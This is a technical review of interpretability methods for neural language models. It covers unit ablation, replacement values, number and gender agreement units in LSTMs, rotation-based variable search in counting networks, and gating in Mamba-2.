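Lee and colleagues use the term "triggering neurons" for units that set off the output, rather than for input tokens that activate a unit. They tested these units by masking them and examining the GRU's gates. For the word "i", the average reset gate of the storing units fell from 0.860 to 0.594, so less of the stored information could contribute to new values. The average update gate of the units that produce the word rose from 0.067 to 0.410. In their version of the GRU, a higher update gate preserves more of the old value. The triggering units therefore help the stored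 word reach the output.

The number at the end of the input sets the starting point of the count. After that, the tokens fed to the second network hardly matter. Replacing all of them with random tokens left accuracy at 98.0%. The state mostly advances by itself, so seeing the counting units rise from word to word is not evidence that each word moved them.

These results apply to groups of units, and the groups can overlap. For example, some units store the word and later help to produce it. The main results also lack a comparison with random groups of the same size, which matters most for the storing units because zeroing can disrupt the network in general ways. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar intervention on a single recurrent unit, replacing its value at one step with its value at some step of a different sequence.

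### Selective units with little effect

A unit may respond strongly to a feature without contributing much to the outputs associated with that feature. Recent evidence comes mostly from transformers. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation written by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 had significantly different average activations on the two texts. Setting 50 of the most discriminating neurons to zero raised the style score of the model's generated text from 0.793 to 0.997, while zeroing only one or five lowered it.

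This is weak evidence about literary style. The score combines short words, sentence length and commas, and the model generated text from only three prompts. The paper also reports the largest difference between the texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. The 83% of neurons that distinguish the two texts probably don't all have much to do with style, since the texts differ in many other ways. Each passage also overlapped with the next, so the passages weren't independent. Still, the study illustrates why a difference in activation doesn't reliably predict the effect of ablation.

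Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, make a stronger comparison using LLaMA2-7B, also a transformer. They zeroed sets of neurons chosen in three ways and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages:

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 |
| "English" neurons chosen by activation | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 |
| The same number chosen at random | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 |
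| "English" neurons chosen by relevance to the output | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 |

Zeroing the neurons chosen by activation had almost no effect on English, and less than zeroing random ones. Zeroing the neurons chosen by relevance, using a version of the relevance propagation described earlier, reduced English and Vietnamese accuracy by the same proportion, 24%, so those neurons mattered but weren't specific to English. Le and Li describe such neurons as language-selective but not exclusive, which seems too generous for this set.

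In earlier work on image classifiers, a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor predictor of its importance to overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a response to that work, reports that selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to specific classes. Similarly, ablating a link unit might greatly change the network's predictions at closing brackets but hardly change its average loss. If the ablation affected one character in 200, the average loss would change by 1/200 of the change at that character.

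The effect of switching off neurons also depends on how researchers select them. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off just 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the total, reduced a language model's performance by 17.8%. These were the neurons whose estimated impact differed most between examples of the task and random text. Switching off 28 random neurons, or the 28 with the highest average impact, made little difference.

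### When other units compensate

A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a unit is unimportant. Other units may already carry the same information, or they may change in response to the ablation and compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* uses the term self-repair for this compensation in language models. In a recurrent network, compensation could also happen over time, as other units respond to the missing value at the next step.

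To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can record the activations of all the other units during the ablation. If they barely change and the output is unaffected, the information was probably redundant. If they change substantially, the researcher can ablate the unit again while holding the other units at their original values. A larger effect the second time would show that the other units had been compensating.

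Ablating units together is the usual way to detect redundancy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a case in which single ablations suggested that selective units were no more important than others, while ablating several at a time suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Six have the largest measured effects, and the other six come from a ranking by estimated effect, so that the selection doesn't automatically exclude neurons that are weak alone. The results show which pairs interact and whether two sets with no neurons in common can do the same job.

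The effect of removing several units together can't be inferred by adding up the effects of removing each one. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons in a language model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons. Removing a whole group usually made the model's predictions worse, but the sum of the individual effects had the opposite sign in every group. The median effect of removing one neuron was also smaller than the change caused by a sham edit the size of a rounding error. Recurrent networks often have only hundreds of units, so each may have a larger effect, but a sham edit is still a useful check.

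Researchers can also compare the effect of removing a unit with the effect of removing each of the others, as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) does for number units in a network of 1,300 units. This shows whether the effect is unusually large, but not whether another unit is compensating for the removed one.

### Choosing the replacement value

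Setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily turn it off. If a unit rests at −0.8 and rises to 0.8 inside quotations, zero is halfway between its two usual values. The network may rarely have seen this value in training, so a worse prediction may result from the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of the unit's information. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zeros for this reason and instead uses each neuron's value from a run on another input.

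The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the unit's mean activation over many inputs as another replacement value. The mean can be as unusual as zero. For example, the sentiment unit's final activations on IMDB reviews form two peaks, and their mean may lie in the gap between them. The line-length cell's activation falls steadily along each line, so its mean is a normal value, but it corresponds to a position partway along the line. Holding the cell at that value would give the network misleading information about position instead of removing that information.

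The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation of neurons in several language models. The drops in accuracy from the two methods had correlations of 0.80 to 0.98. But for one method of selecting neurons, a measure of how necessary the neurons were was lower with means than with zeros in two Llama models (0.36 versus 0.49 in one and 0.39 versus 0.48 in the other). Testing at least two replacement values would reveal such differences.

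A value from a minimal pair is usually best for testing a token's effect, because it is the value the unit takes when that token changes. Even then, the patched value may conflict with the rest of the state. For example, if the unit's value comes from outside a quotation and the other units' values come from inside one, the combination may never occur naturally. Patching related units together reduces the conflict, but the result then applies to the group.

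Overwriting a unit with a series of values can show whether its effect is gradual or appears only at an extreme. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that changing one neuron in an English–Spanish model by increasing amounts turned a plural translation into a singular one. Gender was harder to control, and changing the tense in Chinese took a fairly large value. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that overwriting can work but not how often it does. If a unit changes the output only well outside its normal range, the network probably doesn't use it that way on ordinary text.

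## Number and gender units tested with controlled sentences

An English verb in the present tense has to agree with its subject in number, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet", even when other words separate them. After "the boys near the car", a network that predicts the next word should favour "greet", although the last noun it read was singular. To do that, its state must still carry the number of "boys". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used controlled sentences and removed individual units to find those that carry this information.

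The network is a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, and it was not trained specifically on agreement. Chien and colleagues also studied this network, as did Lu and colleagues. Lakretz and colleagues number its units from 1 to 1,300, so units above 650 are in the second layer.

### Sentences that cross the numbers of two nouns

The test sentences follow seven templates. The shortest gives sentences like "the boy greets the guy". Three others put one adverb, two adverbs or a pair such as "openly and deliberately" before the verb. The last three add a phrase after the subject, as in "the boy near Pat", "the boy near the car" and "the boy near the car kindly". The words come from small pools, including 20 nouns, 15 verbs and five prepositions.

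Every sentence has a singular and a plural version. When a second common noun comes before the verb, its number also varies, giving four combinations in a factorial design. Each of the 18 conditions has 600 sentences, for a total of 10,800.

The network reads each sentence up to the verb and is counted as correct if it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It reads the same three ordinary sentences before every test sentence, so each test starts from the same state.

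A network that always copied the number of the most recent noun would score 100% when the two nouns matched and 0% when they differed.

### Removing one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn by holding it at zero. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had by far the largest effects. Lu and colleagues call the same units 125 and 337, counting from zero within the layer. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with a dash where the fall was less than 10%:

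| Words before the verb | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy near the car" | 99.2 | – | – |
| "the boy near the cars" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "the boys near the car" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "the boys near the cars" | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 substantially lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. With 600 sentences, the margin of error is about four points either way, so falls of 44 and 33 points are too large to be chance, even after a search through 1,300 units. But the sentences share a small vocabulary, so the margin would be larger for sentences with other words.

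Lakretz and colleagues also tested the network on natural sentences that other researchers had collected from a corpus. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on this set from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10%. Someone who tested only these sentences would probably have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

The corpus set mixes many types of sentence. A 33-point loss on just those with a plural noun after a singular subject would lower the average by ten points only if they made up about 30% of the set.

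The ablation results don't show that either unit carries the subject's number. If a unit pushed the network towards plural verbs by the same amount in every sentence, removing it would also lower accuracy for plural subjects but not singular ones. To rule this out, we need to check whether the unit's activation changes with the subject's number.

### What the gates do at each word

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the average cell and gate values in each condition. For the singular unit, the main events in "the boy near the cars greets" are:

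- At "boy", the forget gate drops and clears the cell. The input gate opens and a negative value enters. If the word is "boys" instead, the input gate stays nearly shut.
- At "near" and "the", the forget gate stays close to 1, which preserves the value.
- At "cars", the input gate is shut, so the plural noun hardly changes the cell. The output gate opens, because the network has to predict the verb at this point.

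The plural unit does much the same for plural subjects. Both units take negative values, and their outgoing weights have matching signs. For example, the singular unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, so multiplying them by a negative activation raises the score of those forms.

The one departure from this scheme is that the input gate is still slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number. Sentences with subjects such as "the boy scouts near the car" would test this.

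"The boy near the car" and "the boys near the car" differ in one token, so the gap between the average activation traces is the subject noun's token effect, averaged over many nouns, verbs and prepositions. This is experimental evidence that the subject noun causes the difference in activation, and it rules out the possibility that the units favour one verb form regardless of the subject. The same comparison between "car" and "cars" shows that the second noun has little effect on either unit.

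It is less certain which property of the noun matters, because plural nouns are generally rarer than their singular forms, so the conditions differ in noun frequency as well as number. Number is the more plausible explanation because the outgoing weights separate singular from plural verbs. Repeating the test with nouns that are more common in the plural, such as "parents", would show which property matters.

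The subject is the first noun in every template, so a unit that stored the first noun's number would produce the same traces as one that stored the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues mention that other researchers have suggested LSTMs might rely on this shortcut.

A later study of Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, provides evidence against it. In "Il figlio dice che il ragazzo ama" ("The son says that the boy loves"), the main number unit stores the number of "figlio", returns to its baseline after "dice", and then stores the number of "ragazzo". When the sentence instead begins "Il figlio che il ragazzo" ("The son that the boy"), without "dice", the unit keeps the number of "figlio" until the main verb. English sentences whose first noun is not the subject, such as "Near the cars the boy greets the guy", would test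 it further.

The gate traces show that changing the subject changes the unit's values, and the ablations show that removing the unit changes the choice of verb. Together, these results suggest but don't directly show that the subject affects the verb through the unit. A direct test would run the network on "the boys near the car" while giving unit 776 its values from "the boy near the car", but Lakretz and colleagues don't report one. The path interventions of Lu and colleagues, described earlier, support the inference because they changed a route that runs largely through the second layer's cells.

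### Short-range units that follow the last noun

Removing unit 776 or 988 did little harm to the network's choice of verb in easier sentences, where the verb came directly after the subject or only one or two adverbs separated them. Grammatical number must therefore also be available elsewhere in the state, which counts against any claim that these two units alone store it.

Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict the subject's number from the activations of all units except 776 and 988, recorded just after the subject. They then tested the probe at every later word in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. Their measure is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural subjects, 0.5 for chance, and 0 for perfect separation with the labels reversed.

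The probe's score was high until the word before the second noun, then fell to about 0. A score near 0, unlike one of 0.5, means that the probe classified the state after "the boy near the cars" as following a plural subject, so these units had switched to the number of the new noun. Probes on units 776 and 988 scored highly throughout.

Lakretz and colleagues call units 776 and 988 long-range units, and they use "short-range units" for those that track the number of the most recent noun. They identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Each one's outgoing weights separate singular from plural verbs, and its activity switches when a noun of the other number appears. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy templates more than removing ten random units did ($p < 0.01$ against 1,000 random sets). This is experimental evidence that these units affect the choice of verb.

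The distinction explains much of the earlier table. In "the boys near the cars", the short-range units have the right number because "cars" is also plural, so removing 776 lowers accuracy less than in "the boys near the car". But accuracy on "the boys near the car" fell only to 48.0%, and it should have fallen close to zero if only the last noun's number remained after the removal. Something else must still favour the plural in about half of the sentences, perhaps other units that retain some information about the subject.

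Short-range units may also cause the intact network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always carried the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units interfered, but they left this for future work. A simple test would be to remove the ten short-range units and check whether accuracy on "the boy near the cars" rises above 87.2%.

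### How unit 1150 may control storage

The number units must hold their values until the verb and then release them, so something has to signal that the verb is still to come. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal in units that track syntactic depth, which they defined as the number of phrases still open at a word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

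Depth tends to increase with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words would seem to track depth. The researchers therefore generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words. From these they selected words at positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, with every combination equally common, so that position did not predict depth in the sample. This gave 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences, about 112 words for each of the 36 combinations.

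A regression on the hidden state explained 85% of the variation in depth on test data, and adjusting for word frequency barely changed this. Removing the few units with unusually large regression weights, the "syntax units", together harmed agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random sets of the same size. The effect was clearest for singular subjects before plural nouns ($p < 0.001$) and marginal for plural subjects before singular nouns ($p = 0.052$).

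One of the syntax units, unit 1150, had a particularly clear pattern, in which its activity rose between the subject and the main verb and dropped immediately afterwards. This also happened when another verb came in between, and in sentences with two extra nouns and two extra verbs. The other syntax units had no such recognisable pattern. Although the sentences were controlled, the interpretation of unit 1150 comes from comparing traces across structures that differ in many words at once. Replacing the main verb with "and" would extend the subject instead of completing it, and would show whether the verb causes the drop.

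The proposed link between unit 1150 and the number units is based on the network's weights. Each gate sums weighted signals from all the units in its layer. The weights from 1150 to the two number units' forget gates were positive, at 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight. Its weights to their input gates were negative, at 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below the average. While 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way.

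This mechanism is plausible, but the weights show only how strongly 1150 can affect the gates, not what the gates would do without it. The search that found 776 and 988 also removed 1150 on its own, but only removing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance in the hardest conditions. The number units must therefore be able to store number without 1150 at least some of the time. A stronger test would set 1150 to a negative value just before the second noun. If the mechanism is right, the input gates should open and the number units should start to take on that noun's number.

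### Do the same units appear in other networks?

A unit's index is meaningful only within one training run, because each run starts from different random weights. However, the number of units that matter and how they behave can recur across runs. The Italian study compared 20 LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights, removing units in order of their individual effects. For plural subjects before singular nouns, every network performed at chance after losing fewer than four units. In 19 of the 20, the units had the same gate pattern as in English, with the input gate opening at the subject and then closing. Seven of those 19 represented singular and plural with opposite signs of one unit's value, so networks do not always use separate singular and plural units.

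The Italian study also predicted that a network with so few long-range units would have trouble storing two subjects' numbers at once. In "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids", the network must store the number of "son" until "avoids" and that of "girl" until "loves". When the two subjects differed in number, the network got most of the inner verbs wrong but did better than chance on the outer verbs, even though those were further from their subjects. Nested sentences of this kind are rare in the training text, which may also contribute to the errors, but their rarity alone would not explain why the inner verb usually took the number of the outer subject.

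Grammatical gender is a useful comparison because a noun's gender usually can't be worked out from its meaning. In Italian, removing three units lowered average accuracy on gender agreement to near chance when the intervening noun had the other gender. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) reported that an LSTM handled French gender agreement well across long phrases and suggested removing units to find out how it did so.

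Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, removed one unit at a time from eight two-layer French networks. The sentences tested adjectives, as in "la robe est bleue" ("the dress is blue"), and past participles, with up to 11 words between the noun and the tested word. Some sentences included a second noun, as in "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), and the researchers varied its gender and number. In some constructions with a second noun of the other gender, removing one unit lowered accuracy by over 40%.

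The paper gives three ranges for the number of critical units per network: one to five in the abstract, two or three in the results section, and one to three in the table of individual networks. Some of the difference may come from the threshold for calling a unit critical. For the network studied most closely, the table lists units 870, 1098 and 958, but the graphs also mark others, including 777, 917 and 987, whose effects are unusually large in certain constructions. The count depends on how large an effect must be and how many constructions it must appear in.

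In every network, only a few units are critical for gender. Some networks have separate units for singular and plural nouns, while others have one unit that affects both. In the network analysed most closely, the gender units change at the noun and hold their values until the adjective or participle, much like the number units in English and Italian.

Sukumaran and colleagues also call unit 958 a syntax unit, but they identified it from ablation and its traces, without the depth regression that Lakretz and colleagues used. It may therefore have a different function from unit 1150.

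### Default forms

Removing the French gender units damaged agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine gender may be stored redundantly or diffusely, but it might not be stored at all. A network that defaulted to the masculine form whenever it lacked gender information would get every masculine sentence right and every feminine one wrong. Their abstract describes some units as preferring default forms such as the masculine, which is hard to reconcile with the larger effect on feminine nouns.

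The idea of a default comes from *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019). They applied an extended version of contextual decomposition to Lakretz and colleagues' English network, using the same templates. The scores for plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but those for singular verbs did not. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that the singular is a default built into the network's weights.

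Lakretz and colleagues had suggested the opposite. The English plural verb form is usually more common, because it is also the infinitive, so a network that defaulted to the more frequent form would predict the plural. This could explain why the full network did worse on "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car".

Removing unit 988 does harm, so the singular can't be a complete default in this network. Perhaps the network favors singular verbs without other evidence, but relies on 988 to outweigh short-range units that have switched to tracking a plural noun. A more direct test of the default would be to use a subject such as "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and plural, and record which verb form the network gives a higher probability.

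The Italian results fit a singular default better. As more units were missing, average accuracy for plural subjects before singular nouns fell to about 10%, well below chance. Short-range units that tracked the singular noun could have caused some of this drop, but accuracy stayed higher for singular subjects before plural nouns, where the same units would also favour the wrong verb. The Italian networks had no comparable default for gender, so the masculine default that Sukumaran and colleagues propose may depend on the language or on the test sentences.

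### Agreement in transformers

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of swap that would complete the English study, but in a transformer. It tested 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, in a model with about a billion parameters, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Setting these components to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Giving them their values from the other sentence in the pair produced 83% of the change caused by swapping the subject itself.

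Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active on plural nouns but respond to singular nouns much as they do to non-nouns, as we would expect if the network treats singular as the default. The set of components also worked on sentences with relative clauses but failed when the researchers added an adverb.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that several types of agreement share units in seven transformers, although they describe their analyses as mainly correlational.

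## Features carried by many units together

A single unit may respond to several unrelated features, and a network may spread one feature over many units. *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) illustrates the first problem with a hypothetical unit whose activation is −1.0 for a large dark block, −0.2 for a small dark one, 0.2 for a small bright one and 1.0 for a large bright one. Making the block larger raises the activation by 0.8 if the block is bright and lowers it by 0.8 if it is dark. The average effect of size is therefore zero, even though the activation's distance from zero gives the size exactly.

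Hintze and colleagues also trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to remember three binary facts, such as a moving block's size, brightness and direction. They estimated how much information each unit carried about each fact, then set groups of units to zero. Removing the units that carried the most information about a fact harmed answers about that fact the most. But the networks spread every fact over several units, and some units carried more than one. A shortage of units can't explain this, since each network had 12 units for three facts.

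In the plain networks, information also moved between units over time, especially when training always used the same delay before the answer, so a claim about one unit could be true at one step and false at the next. GRUs and LSTMs mostly kept the information in the same units. These tiny networks read simulated sensor values, so the results don't show how common mixed units are in language models.

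### Two weak units with an exact sum

Suppose units A and B mostly follow line position, in opposite directions, and each is 0.1 higher inside a quotation:

| Character | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquoted, early in the line | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unquoted, late in the line | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Quoted, early in the line | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Quoted, late in the line | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

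If the four cases are equally common, each unit has a correlation of only 0.10 with quotation, while their sum has a correlation of 1. A search for the best single unit would probably miss both units. Removing the opening quotation mark lowers each unit by 0.1, but that looks small compared with the change of 1.0 between the two halves of the line.

Patching unit A alone doesn't transfer the feature either. Suppose we take its value, −0.4, from a quoted character early in the line and put it into the state for an unquoted character late in the line. The sum becomes −0.9, which never occurs normally.

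The solution is to replace the sum and keep the difference. The late, unquoted character has a sum of 0 and a difference, A − B, of 1.0. Changing the sum to 0.2 gives A = 0.6 and B = −0.4, the values for a quoted character at that point in the line. Apart from their scale, the sum and difference are the two original axes rotated by 45 degrees. With hundreds of units, nobody can guess the right rotation, but a computer can learn one.

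### Finding a count by rotating the state

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland used a learned rotation to look for a count. Their networks read between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens followed by a marker, then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. None of the three kinds of demonstration token stood for a number. The main GRUs and LSTMs each had 128 units and were over 99% accurate.

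The researchers compared the networks with a simple program that has two variables. Count rises by one at each demonstration token and falls by one at each response, while Phase records whether the marker has appeared. The program stops when Count returns to zero. An alternative program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

To test for Count, they used a method called distributed alignment search:

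1. Run the network on a target sequence and a source sequence, stopping each at a random demonstration or response token.
2. Multiply both states by the same rotation matrix $Q$. For an LSTM, the state includes both the hidden and cell values.
3. Replace some of the target's rotated coordinates with the source's, then rotate the result back.
4. Let the network continue the target sequence from this new state.
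5. Compare its output with what the program would produce if only Count had changed. Adjust $Q$ to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone.
6. Repeat this on 10,000 training pairs, then measure accuracy on 1,000 new pairs.

The swap in step 3 gives the state

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates to replace. For example, if the target has two demonstrations, the marker and one response, its Count is 1. If the source has three demonstrations and no marker, its Count is 3. After a successful swap, the network should produce three more responses instead of one. A trial counts as correct only if every response and the stop token are right.

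| Variable | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| Phase | 93.7% | 99.1% |
| Demonstration count in the rival program | 48.1% | 54.2% |
| Response count in the rival program | 41.7% | 53.7% |

These results favour a single count that rises before the marker and falls after it. In a smaller LSTM with 20 units, Grant and colleagues found two units that closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the right output in only 39.9% of trials. Swapping a single direction across all the units, found with a more flexible linear map, gave the right output in 82.6%. The counting neurons that Liu and colleagues identified by regression might also fail a swap test.

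The comparison may understate the role of the two units, though. Grant and colleagues number them within the hidden state, so the swap may have left the old count in the cell state. Swapping the same two units in both vectors would show whether it did.

The count also depends on the task. When demonstrations and responses used the same token, the GRUs scored only 37.0% for Count and 37.3% for Phase, although the LSTMs still scored 95% or more. One of these GRUs had a quite different main pattern, in which its state moved along a line during the demonstrations, returned to the start at the marker, and then moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the count.

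### Tokens stored at different magnitudes

A rotation can separate features only if they have different directions. Suppose one unit stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as 0.472. Changing the first digit to 5 raises the activation by 0.1, and changing the last to 3 raises it by 0.001. Changing any of the digits moves the activation along the same axis, so no rotation can separate them.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found that small GRUs do something similar with many units. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and had to repeat the tokens in order, with each output becoming the next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all got at least 95% of the sequences right.

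Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by trying to change stored tokens in the state at the end of the input. The first was that each position has its own set of directions, which a learned rotation would find. The second was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own set. The third was that all positions share the same directions but use different magnitudes. These are the percentages of trials in which the network then produced exactly the intended sequence:

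| What the intervention changed | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for one position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A token at its position's magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The magnitude explanation came from examining the gates that let new values into the state. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually over the sequence, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In a 1,024-unit network, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, so each position had its own units and tests of single units could work well in that network.

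To change the token at position $j$, the magnitude intervention adds

$$s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

to the state, where $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. Here $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are learned vectors for the two tokens, and $s_j$ gives the scale for each unit at that position. The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are also learned. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scales could not shrink exponentially, accuracy was only 21%.

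The network can read the tokens out in order because the first has the largest scale and dominates the state. Once the network has produced that token and received it as input, it can subtract the token from the state, leaving the second dominant. Ordinary probes failed to read the whole sequence at once from a 64-unit state, but a probe that removed each token before reading the next was 98% accurate.

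This arrangement saves space. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 dimensions of the state. The network reuses the same directions across positions, so it has to distinguish only 30 tokens, each at nine scales.

A researcher who tests one unit at a time would find no unit for the fifth token, because the same units store every token. The researcher might also dismiss the later tokens as unimportant because their effects are small, even though the network repeats them correctly. Token swaps can still reveal the pattern if the researcher makes the same swap at every position and compares the sizes of the effects. In the digit example, raising a digit by one has effects of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at successive positions. A steady ratio like this would suggest storage by magnitude.

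Csordás and colleagues point out that this method suits sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order. They tested only GRUs on a simple task, so it isn't clear whether networks trained on ordinary text store tokens this way.

### Can the search find a variable that the network doesn't use?

A rotation of a 128-unit state has 8,128 adjustable numbers, so a search might find a rotation that controls the output through a mechanism the network never uses on its own. Testing on new pairs shows that the control is reliable, but it doesn't rule this out.

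Suppose unit P is 1 inside quotations and 0 outside, but nothing in the network uses it. Unit Q is always 0 on ordinary text, but raising it makes a closing quotation mark more likely. P and Q are both 0 in an unquoted target, while P is 1 and Q is 0 in a quoted source. Replacing the target's P + Q with the source's, while keeping the target's P − Q, gives the target P = 0.5 and Q = 0.5. The prediction changes because Q has risen, so the search seems to have found a quotation variable.

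Two checks can reveal the mistake. The first is to swap both units completely, which has no effect here because Q is 0 in both runs. The second is to check whether the swapped state is normal, and here it is not, because Q is never 0.5 on ordinary text. In the earlier example with A and B, swapping both units does transfer the quotation feature, and swapping their sum produces a normal state. For the counting networks, a researcher could compare each swapped state with the states the network reaches naturally at the same count and phase.

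Grant and colleagues found a related problem when they allowed any invertible linear map instead of only rotations. The GRUs' scores for the rival program's two counts rose from 48.1% to 91.7% and from 41.7% to 92.2%. The variable Count is the difference between these two counts, so a linear map can construct one program's variables from the other's. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a high score from such a map doesn't show which program the network follows.

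As a control, the researchers tested a third program that moves along a fixed interval in steps of varying size. With linear maps, it scored 72.2% on a GRU from the main task and 89.4% on one from the task with a shared token. Both scores were lower than Count's, so a linear map can't fit every program equally well. However, the researchers had based this program partly on how the shared-token GRU's state moves, so the 89.4% is hard to interpret because the program may be partly right for that network. Better controls would be a program that doesn't resemble the network's behaviour, or the same search run on networks with random weights.

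A failed search also needs a control, because the method may miss a variable that is there. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained small GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs as input. The search for directions worked on these networks, so small size alone doesn't explain why it failed on the others.

Their magnitude intervention has the opposite weakness, because it also worked on large GRUs with separate directions for each position. They suggest it worked there because its adjustable scales can imitate those networks' gates closely enough. The case for magnitude storage in the small networks therefore also depends on the other interventions failing and the gates closing gradually.

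### What counts as a unit in Mamba?

In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, each layer contains several heads, and each head's state is a matrix rather than a list of numbers. For one head, the update is

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t C_t$$

where $x_t$ is the head's input, $B_t$ determines where it is written and $C_t$ determines what is read. The gate $\Delta_t$ controls both how much the head writes and, through $a_t$, how much of the old state it keeps. One model with 8 billion parameters has 128 heads per layer, each with a 64 by 128 matrix. That makes 1,048,576 entries in each of its 56 layers.

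Each entry is a unit in the sense used so far, and a researcher can measure its token effect by the usual subtraction. But individual entries are a somewhat arbitrary choice of unit. Because $a_t$ is a single number for the whole head, rotating $B_t$, $C_t$ and the rows of $S_t$ together changes the entries without changing any output. A row, which holds everything written from one input channel, doesn't have this problem. A whole head is another option, and is the natural choice for studying the gate because all its entries share the same gate.

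This gate depends only on the current token's representation in that layer, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the layer's previous state. A first "[" can therefore affect the gate at a second "[" only through an earlier layer or a short convolution, which mixes each token with its close neighbours.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied how an added word changes these gates. Each prompt contained a person's name, then a phone book, then a request for that person's number. In a second version, they put the word "target" just before the relevant entry. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. It also increased the difference between the gates at the relevant digits and those at other digits.

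They then ran the prompt without "target" but set the gates at the ten relevant digits to their values from the prompt with it. Accuracy rose almost to its level with the word. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to its level without the word. This is good evidence that the word helps largely by changing the gates. However, the word also adds as many as two tokens, and the comparison doesn't include an unrelated word as a control. The gate comparison averages over all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't show which heads respond.

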